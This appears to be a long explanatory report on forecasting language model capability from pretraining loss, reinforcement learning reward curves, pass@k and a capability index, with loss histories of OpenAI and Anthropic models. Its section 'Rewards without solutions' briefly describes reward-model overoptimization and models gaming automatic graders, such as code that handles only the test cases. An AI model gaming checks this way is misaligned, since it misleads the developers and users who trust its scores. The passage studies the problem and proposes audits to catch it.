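The snapshots all answered the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the variation. The researchers found that many answers kept switching between right and wrong, even late in training. A model that gives two options almost equal probability can change its answer after a tiny change in its weights, while the loss hardly moves. Larger models were not consistently steadier.

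Averaging scores across all the tasks reduced the standard deviation to 0.006. Averaging the weights of several neighbouring snapshots also made the scores steadier on most tasks and slightly higher. Weight averaging probably works much like learning-rate decay, by removing some of the noise in the weights.

This noise is a good reason to use loss when comparing models that differ only slightly. At a loss of 2.0 in the invented fit, a lead of 0.015 in loss corresponds to only about 0.4 points on the task average. A developer who can measure loss to within a few thousandths can detect that lead well before it is detectable in the task scores.

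Some drops in a score, however, reflect a real decline in performance. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models pretrained on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. In some runs, their performance on later tasks declined while the pretraining loss kept falling, which a team watching only the loss would miss. These are not language models, and most of the comparisons involve further training on each task, so the finding is only a warning.

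### Jumps that come from the metric

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This would seriously limit any forecast based on loss, which usually falls smoothly.

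Du and colleagues describe an explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who proposed that the jump comes from how researchers score the task. Many tests give full credit for a correct answer and none for a nearly correct one, so steady improvement can look sudden.

If a task has 50 steps and one mistake spoils the result, the chance of completing the task is the accuracy per step raised to the power 50. This assumes that every step has the same chance of success and that mistakes are independent.

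| Accuracy per step | Penalty per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 0.083 | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 0.062 | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 0.041 | 13.0% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 60.5% |

As accuracy per step rises smoothly from 0.90 to 0.99, the success rate on a task that requires 50 correct steps rises from about 0.5% to about 60%. The rise from 0.90 to 0.94 adds only 4 points to the success rate, while the equal rise from 0.94 to 0.98 adds 32. The change can look even sharper in test results, because a model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing all of 100 attempts and may well appear unable to do the task.

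The penalty column connects task success to loss. Success on the whole task equals exp(−50 × penalty), so its logarithm changes in direct proportion to the penalty. A researcher who plotted the logarithm, or the accuracy per step, would see no jump and could use weaker models to forecast the result.

Small improvements in per-step accuracy matter more on long tasks. A model with a 0.90 probability of success on each step has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps, and raising that probability to 0.99 extends the length to about 69 steps. Real tasks don't fit this calculation exactly, because a model may correct its mistakes or fail repeatedly for the same reason.

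### Jumps that remain

Du and colleagues tested the explanation on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. Both use multiple-choice questions, so there is no long chain of steps to magnify small improvements. They measured the probability the model assigned to the correct option, which can rise gradually, instead of counting correct answers. This probability still stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold.

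They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower scores are better. This score improved before the threshold, but the improvement was misleading. On four-option questions, a model with no knowledge of the subject scores 0.75 if it gives each option a probability of 0.25, but averages 1.02 if it always gives the first option 0.70 and the others 0.10. It can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by spreading its probabilities evenly, without learning anything about the subject. The models in the experiment did no better than 0.75 until they passed the threshold.

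Du and colleagues hypothesize that the threshold arises from the difficulty of the questions. Learning how multiple-choice questions work seems not to explain it, because scores on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, improved from the start. The researchers also propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

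The two sides are partly describing different tests. The choice of metric can fully explain a jump on a long task with all-or-nothing scoring, but not the results on MMLU. *Small-Scale Experiments* reaches a similar view of the wider literature, that better metrics make some irregular results more regular but don't remove the problem.

A real threshold is much harder to forecast than an artificial one. If the small models all score 25%, a developer can't tell from those scores whether the rise will begin at a loss of 2.2 or 1.8. The developer can switch to a finer measure, such as the loss on the correct answer, but this helps only if that measure is already improving.

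### Forecasting a sudden ability

Researchers can also look inside the model for an early sign of the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, the ability to continue a sequence by recalling what followed the same token earlier in the text. Researchers already knew that a component that directs attention to the previous token usually forms before induction appears.

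Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in random seed. Induction appeared suddenly, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The earlier component crossed its threshold about 975 steps before induction did, and the order in which the models formed it closely matched the order in which they gained induction.

A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, with a correlation of 0.977. But it gave only about 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Studies that report only a correlation between loss and ability can hide this problem, because the correlation doesn't show whether the warning came early enough for a developer to act on it.

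In two tests with settings or text that Howe had not used before, the predicted interval contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs and 9 of 10 runs. The forecasts failed on a third kind of text, which Howe designed so that the early component would be useful for other reasons. On that text, the rule gave a false alarm for all 10 models that could not learn induction. Requiring a second sign, an early change in the models' behaviour, removed the false alarms.

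Changing the learning rate or batch size also changed the amount of warning by a factor of about 2.3, although the early component consistently formed at around 84% of the time to emergence.

This is one researcher's work on very small models and an unusually well-understood ability. The method is promising where researchers understand how an ability develops, but it is of little use for abilities such as finding new proofs or breaking into computer systems, because nobody yet knows which internal component to watch.

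### Scores after post-training

All these forecasts concern base models or small experimental networks, but customers use post-trained models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a base model could achieve after post-training. They collected the scores of about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid to the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded at a given amount of pretraining compute.

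With 10^24 operations, the estimated score was 0.83 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 0.54 on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They reflect what good post-training can achieve, so an average developer should expect lower scores.

The researchers checked the curves by fitting them to older models and testing them on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. In mathematics, more newer models than expected were above the curve. Developers were getting better results from the same pretraining compute, so a forecast made with the old curve would have been too low.

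Base-model scores predicted these limits poorly. A base model with more compute sometimes scored lower than one with less, while the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A forecast based only on base-model scores would have missed most of what the finished model could do in those two areas.

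## Comparing reinforcement learning runs

Laboratories have sharply increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for its o3 reasoning model as for the earlier o1. Teams need to know whether a run is going better than the last one. Pretraining teams can judge this from the loss, but in reinforcement learning the loss is a poor guide to a model's skill.

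### Why the training loss does not track skill

Pretraining losses can be compared over time because the test text stays the same. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes the text it learns from. For mathematics and code, it usually writes several answers to each problem, and an automatic grader gives each answer a reward. GRPO, a widely used method, then calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of all the answers to the same problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

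Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, and the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If 12 are correct, the advantages are 0.25 and −0.75. The 16 advantages add up to zero in both cases.

At the start of an update, the quantity that GRPO maximises is the average of these advantages, which is zero whether the model solves a quarter of its problems or three quarters. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing about a model's ability from a chart of this quantity. Training still works because it needs only the direction in which to shift the weights.

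The objective also changes as the model improves. A correct answer to the same problem has an advantage of 0.75 for the weaker model and 0.25 for the stronger one. When all 16 answers are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on dwarkesh.com, describes reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data, because the model learns to predict its own successful attempts. A lower loss on such data could mean that the model has become better at the problems, or only that its answers have become more alike and easier to predict.

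### Reward curves and two checks

Teams instead plot the share of held-out problems that the model solves. Khatri's team, from Meta and several universities, held out 1,000 problems from a training collection of about 53,000 in mathematics. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times, and the team plotted the average success rate as one point on the reward curve.

The success rate on the training problems is less useful, partly because many methods change the set of problems during the run. If a team drops problems once the model solves them reliably, the remaining ones are harder, and the success rate can fall while the model improves.

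Compute is a better horizontal axis than training steps, because a step takes longer when the model generates longer answers. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. In their standard setup, 64 of 80 processors generated answers and 16 updated the weights. GPU-hours include time when processors sit idle, so more efficient software can be mistaken for a better learning method. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting arithmetic operations.

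Response length helps explain changes in the curve. Models often write longer answers as training continues, and an answer that reaches the length limit is cut off. Khatri's team found that runs with a batch size of 768 answers typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, and didn't recover without intervention. In stable runs with the same batch size, the share of answers cut off stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

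Many teams also track entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It equals the model's expected loss on text it generates itself. When entropy is very low, repeated attempts at a problem are nearly identical, so training has few differences to reinforce. But entropy is a weak guide to quality. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 and found almost the same entropy at each step, though the larger batch gave much better results on separate mathematics tests.

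### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri's team combined several existing techniques into a training method called ScaleRL and described its reward curve with an S-shaped formula:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate on held-out problems after compute C. The formula has four parameters.

- R0 is the success rate at the start of the run.
- A is the ceiling, the success rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
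- Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the eventual gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, and 9 times as much if B is 2.

When C is much larger than Cmid, the formula approaches A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. This has the same form as the pretraining power law, except that the curve rises toward a ceiling, A, instead of falling toward a loss floor.

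Two hypothetical runs illustrate why the parameters matter. Both start at 20% and have a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and a Cmid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 75% and a Cmid of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Run one | Run two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| 4,000 | 52.0% | 47.5% |
| 7,000 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 16,000 | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 72.9% |

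Run one leads after 4,000 GPU-hours, but a team that chose its method on that basis would choose the wrong one for a long run. The two runs are level at 7,000 GPU-hours. By then run one has made seven eighths of its total gain and run two less than two thirds, so run two has more improvement left.

The ScaleRL experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 processors. Most tests used a model with 8 billion parameters and lasted from about 3,500 to 16,000 GPU-hours, while the longest run lasted 100,000. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run, leaving out the first 1,500 because early progress follows a different pattern, and then predicted the rest. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the later measurements stayed close to the predicted curve. A fit to the whole run gave 0.655, a difference within the error of about 0.02 that the team estimated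 from three repeated runs. A power law fitted to the same first half gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem.

The forecast is less impressive than a doubling of compute suggests, because little of the gain remained to predict. With the published values of Cmid (10,909) and B (1.70), the run had made about 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000. The shorter runs, which the team fitted up to 8,000 GPU-hours and continued to 16,000, had also made about 90% of their gain before the forecast began. The researchers could therefore tell where an already flattening curve would end, but these tests don't show that anyone could have predicted the ceiling from the first few per cent of a run.

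The formula also does not help with an unstable run. When the team tried a version of DeepSeek's published method, training broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours as the length limit cut off more and more answers.

### Choices that raise the ceiling

A developer can use this formula to check whether a change to the method makes a run faster or raises its maximum success rate. Changes that raise the maximum are the most valuable, since extra compute cannot make up for a low one. These are fitted values from several ScaleRL runs.

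| Run | Ceiling (A) | Cmid, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches both raised the ceiling but took about four times as long to reach the halfway point, like run two in the example, so they would have looked worse in a short test. The larger model had the highest ceiling and beat the smaller model's result using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

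The training objective also affected the ceiling. Two recent alternatives, CISPO and GSPO, reached clearly higher ceilings than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. The software that generates answers and the software that updates weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Reducing this mismatch by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

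Other choices, such as how the program averages the loss over answers and how it rescales the advantages, mainly affected speed. Sending new weights to the processors that generate answers immediately, instead of waiting for a full round of answers, also made runs much faster, largely by reducing idle time.

Whether a change raises the ceiling or only speeds up learning can depend on the rest of the training method. When the researchers started from the complete ScaleRL method and reversed one choice at a time, every version reached about the same ceiling, including the one without the more precise arithmetic. The more precise arithmetic had prevented a problem that other parts of the final method also reduced, though it still helped the larger model. A laboratory therefore has to test a change within the method it plans to use.

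### Later tests of the curve

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the curve on tasks outside the training problems. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model from Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second version on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the sigmoid to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the run had used nearly twice the compute. They also fitted a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

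Up to step 200, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics-only run followed the simpler formula more closely, while the run with coding problems levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics and for the average over all tasks, but much less reliable for coding and planning. The researchers derived both formulas as approximations of the same learning process over a limited range of compute, so a good fit over that range is weak evidence for either formula. The simpler formula must fail eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

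Short runs leave the ceiling almost undetermined. Run two from the invented example, which has a ceiling of 75%, reaches 23.2% after 250 GPU-hours. A curve with a ceiling of 47.5% and a Cmid of 2,000 reaches 23.1%. No realistic test could separate the two at that point, yet they end more than 27 points apart. They start out so similar because the gain is approximately C × (A − R0)/Cmid when compute is far below Cmid and B is 1, and (A − R0)/Cmid is the same for both curves. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by using the simpler formula for their runs, most of which covered only the early part of the curve.

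*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws (2026)* trained agents to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, and reports accurate forecasts for training jobs up to a hundred times larger. Elo, a rating of relative strength best known from chess, was much more predictable than the average game score. Laboratories might similarly rate language models against one another instead of extrapolating a success rate, though results from games are only weak evidence that this would work.

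### Comparing one generation with the next

The ScaleRL comparisons mostly kept the base model, the problems and the grader the same. Successive generations of commercial models may share none of these, so a chart comparing their reward curves could be badly misleading.

A 60% success rate can't be interpreted without knowing which problems the model attempted. Developers add harder problems as their models improve, so a newer run can start and finish with a lower success rate than an older one and still produce a better model. Pretraining teams can correct for a change of tokenizer by measuring loss in bits per byte, but no equivalent correction exists for a change of problems. A fair comparison requires testing both finished models on the same new problems.

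Graders can also differ, since one may accept any equivalent form of an answer while another requires the final answer in a marked box. *What Will Post-Training Fix? (2026)* sampled a base model 256 times on each of 1,532 mathematics problems and studied the ones it rarely solved. Part of the later improvement came from the model learning to finish with a boxed answer, which is useful to a customer who needs a final answer but doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

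The base model also affects the whole curve. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma, Google's open model, the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A laboratory can separate the effects of the base model and the training method by testing each base model with each method. Suppose the old base model reaches 40% with the old method and 46% with the new one, and the new base model reaches 52% and 61%. The new base model adds 12 points with the old method, and the new method adds 6 points with the old base model. The remaining 3 points of the 21-point gain come from using them together. The full comparison needs two extra runs, so it is probably practical only at reduced scale.

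### Rewards without solutions

A reward curve can also rise because the model has learned to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then trained language models to score highly with the imitators. The imitators' scores kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose, reached a peak and fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the stand-in's score as

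score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are constants. With natural logarithms, the score peaks where log d equals α/β − 1. Training beyond that point lowers the score, which is the measure that matters, even though the reward curve shows no sign of a problem.

Automatic checkers for mathematics and code are harder to fool than a model that imitates human preferences, but they usually check only the result. A coding model can write a program that handles only the test cases, and a mathematics model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recommends reading a random sample of successful answers and reporting how many have invalid reasoning. The early stopping in METR's speedrun test is a related case from 2026.

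The curve can also mislead even when no answer exploits the grader. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with small batches kept improving on held-out problems from the training collection after their scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. The held-out problems were too similar to the training problems to reveal the stall. A team therefore needs at least one test from a different source, preferably with a different grader.

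### One attempt and many attempts

Reward curves normally show the success rate for a single attempt. Researchers also measure pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem is independent and succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented test with equal numbers of easy and hard problems.

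| | p on easy problems | p on hard problems | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 0.02 | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who asks once, but the untrained one is better for someone who can check 256 answers automatically, such as a mathematician with a proof checker.

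According to Qu's summary of a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning did much better than base models on one attempt, but base models often caught up when both had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. OpenAI's Pachocki holds a similar view and gives the example of GPT-4, which could already make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning before the company developed training specifically to strengthen it.

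The narrowing may instead come from another stage of training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to its snapshots. When they first taught the model to imitate written solutions, a step known as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school mathematics but lowered pass@32. When they skipped that step, both rose. Narrowing therefore isn't inevitable, although base models may need many more than 32 attempts to catch up.

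Cheng and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics, as Yue's team had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

The researchers also classified the strategies in the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that training produced new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. The researchers' theory doesn't depend on new strategies, since making a rare but valid strategy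 more common can raise pass@1024, and suppressing one can lower it.

Researchers can study the effects of reinforcement learning more closely in chess, because they can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes moved a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. These changes help explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

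Reinforcement learning can't reward a success that never occurs. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, about 99.8% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one and provide no signal. Qu showed that reinforcement learning could fail even when small models had mastered every step of a task separately, if they never happened to put the steps together during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions, reinforcement learning produced large gains. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed (2026)* reaches a compatible conclusion in a simple artificial setting, finding that reinforcement learning itself does not determine whether training only sharpens existing behaviour.

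Differences in the base models' starting abilities explain part of the conflict between these results. Training tends to narrow the range of problems a model can solve when the base model can already solve most of them, and can widen it when the base model's correct answers are rare but not absent. A comparison of two runs should therefore report success rates for both one attempt and many. The many-attempt rate should be measured on problems whose answers are hard to guess, since random guessing on four-option questions would score 99% with 16 attempts (pass@16).

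### Predicting the result from the base model's loss

If later training mostly builds on what the base model can already do, the pretraining loss should help predict the result. The most direct test is the chess study. Shen and colleagues combined different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning in 36 ways, using models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. They summarised the results as

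R = f(L) + g × (log C − log Cref)

L is the pretraining loss on held-out games, C is the reinforcement learning compute, and Cref is a fixed reference amount. The function f converts the loss into a success rate at Cref. If the logarithms are to base 10, the slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

Models with a lower pretraining loss had higher success rates after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest reference compute and 0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted results after a lot of reinforcement learning better than it predicted results before any. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, while model size had a weaker effect on the rate of improvement.

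Suppose the base model with the lower loss has an f(L) of 0.50 and a slope of 0.06, and another has an f(L) of 0.42 and a slope of 0.04. With a hundredth of the reference compute, their success rates are 38% and 34%. At the reference compute, they are 50% and 42%, so the lower-loss model's lead doubles from 4 to 8 percentage points.

The researchers found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, using 14 snapshots taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of training on mostly mathematical text. In both experiments, the models within each comparison learned from the same kind of text, the setting in which loss also best predicts task scores. The results don't show that loss could rank base models from different laboratories. But they suggest that the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning grows with the budget (about 20% to 28% in the chess models),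 so laboratories have reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning even without a limit on loss.

A model with a higher final score has not necessarily gained more from reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues compared their model with one four times larger, trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics before and after reinforcement learning, but it didn't gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. A base model's average loss on general text could easily fail to reflect that difference. The base model's pass@k on the task itself better predicted its performance after reinforcement learning.

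Test scores after supervised fine-tuning can also be a poor guide to scores after reinforcement learning. For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, test scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same fine-tuning examples kept improving the fine-tuning scores but often left less room for gains from reinforcement learning. The loss on held-out reasoning examples rose during this repetition, revealing overfitting that was not visible in the test scores. That loss and pass@k with many attempts both predicted scores after reinforcement learning much better than the fine-tuning test scores did.

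Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coverage Principle* why average loss can fail here. Reinforcement learning works only if the model produces a good answer at least sometimes, so its success depends on how often good answers are too improbable to find. They call this the coverage profile. For N attempts, it is the share of answers in the data to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability.

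Suppose model X gives every good answer half its true probability. Model Y gives 95% of them the right probability and the other 5% only a thousandth of it. The excess loss per answer is 0.69 for X (the logarithm of 2) and 0.35 for Y (5% of the logarithm of 1,000), so Y looks better on loss. But coverage for 100 attempts depends on how many good answers get at least a hundredth of their true probability, which is all of them for X and 95% for Y. On a small artificial reasoning task, Chen's team found that the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and that coverage better predicted success over many attempts.

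Results from earlier training may predict gains on individual problems better than any measurement of the base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* reports that independent reinforcement learning runs tend to improve performance on the same problems, and that existing trained models predict these gains better than signals available before training. A laboratory can use earlier results this way when it trains another version from the same base model, but not for its first run on a new one.

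## Checking published loss histories against measured capability

Shen and colleagues found the link between pretraining loss and later success by studying small models whose training they controlled. The loss histories of OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rougher check on commercial models. Kaplan published the losses alongside the models' scores on an index of overall capability, so readers can see whether the models with lower losses were also more capable.

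### How the capability index works

The index, called AECI, is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both use item response theory, a method for comparing people who have taken different exams. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and picks the values that best fit all the known results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard version for an index of mathematical ability, in which the chance of a correct answer is

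1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The constant a sets how sharply a question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, three invented models would get these scores on an easy test and a hard one.

| Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |

The step from 2 to 4 adds 10 percentage points on the easy test and 46 on the hard one, but it counts as the same gain in ability on both. A developer can therefore place a new model on the scale even after retiring the tests that older models took. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, says the company can estimate a score from any subset of its benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks are internal, and outsiders can't check their results.

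The final step rescales the scores to convenient numbers. Epoch AI rescaled its mathematics index to match ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scores 130 on AECI, but this agreement means little if Anthropic used the same model to set its scale. A slightly more informative comparison is between the AECI score of OpenAI's o3, which is 149, and the 150 that Epoch set for GPT-5, which OpenAI released about four months after o3.

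The two indices are still separate measurements. In April, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview so that readers would not confuse the internal index with Epoch's public leaderboard.

The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 gives a sense of scale, but a point has no fixed practical meaning because the spacing of the scores depends on the formula and the choice of benchmarks.

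### The two histories

OpenAI gives only a few of its losses in the text of its post and plots the rest. Most of the exact values below come from press accounts of the companies' charts, chiefly those by IT之家 and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The entries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 follow the description in thezvi, and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol follows Suleyman's comparison with Microsoft's model. Blank cells mean these accounts give no score.

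| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | roughly 0.82 | |
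| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | |

For Anthropic, the date of Fable 5.2 comes from techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, because 机器之心 appears to place its release in September.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
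| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
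| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that its models predict text better. Readers can see when each curve was flat and when it fell faster, and can compare a company's recent pace with its own earlier pace.

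The two companies' AECI scores aren't directly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. This probably favours Claude, so comparisons within one company are safer.

The dates also mix two kinds of event. A released model is dated from when customers, or selected partners in the case of Mythos Preview, could first use it, while an unreleased model is dated from when it existed inside the company. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A line from a released model to a later unreleased one therefore makes progress look somewhat faster than it was.

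### Similar losses, different scores

Kaplan's clearest examples are models with nearly the same loss but very different capability. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.002, but AECI rose by 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to about 140.

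The simplest explanation is that the models in each group share a base model or have very similar ones. Their losses would then be nearly equal, and the rise in AECI would measure what Anthropic and OpenAI gained from post-training and from letting models reason longer before answering.

GPT-4.5 shows a different mismatch between loss and capability. It was a larger model with a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored 12 points lower. It had not gone through the heavy reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for its reasoning models. Arranging three of the models by loss and training shows what the comparison lacks.

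| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of about 0.88 | GPT-4.5: 137 | no score |

Within the first column, the model with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. If the two improvements added up, a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 would have scored about 159. The chess results suggest that it might have done even better, since models pretrained on more games also gained more from reinforcement learning. These scores therefore show that a lower loss helped less at this stage than a large amount of reinforcement learning, not that it was useless.

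Even the 10 points are not due to loss alone, since OpenAI had probably improved its post-training in the nine months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's figures don't support a fixed ratio between drops in loss and gains in capability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, AECI rose 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. At that rate, the fall in loss from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra should have come with a gain of about 50 points. AECI rose by only 27, even though OpenAI presumably kept improving its reinforcement learning over the same period.

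For Claude models, the AECI gain for each 0.01 drop in loss also changed, from about 10 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5 to about 7 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Some of this change could come from the scale of the index, since a point near 180 may not represent the same advance as a point near 140.

### Pachocki's thresholds

In OpenAI's post, Pachocki describes the company's history as a series of abilities that appeared as the loss fell. He links a loss of about 0.99 to fluent conversation. He says GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, and that below 0.8 OpenAI saw what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

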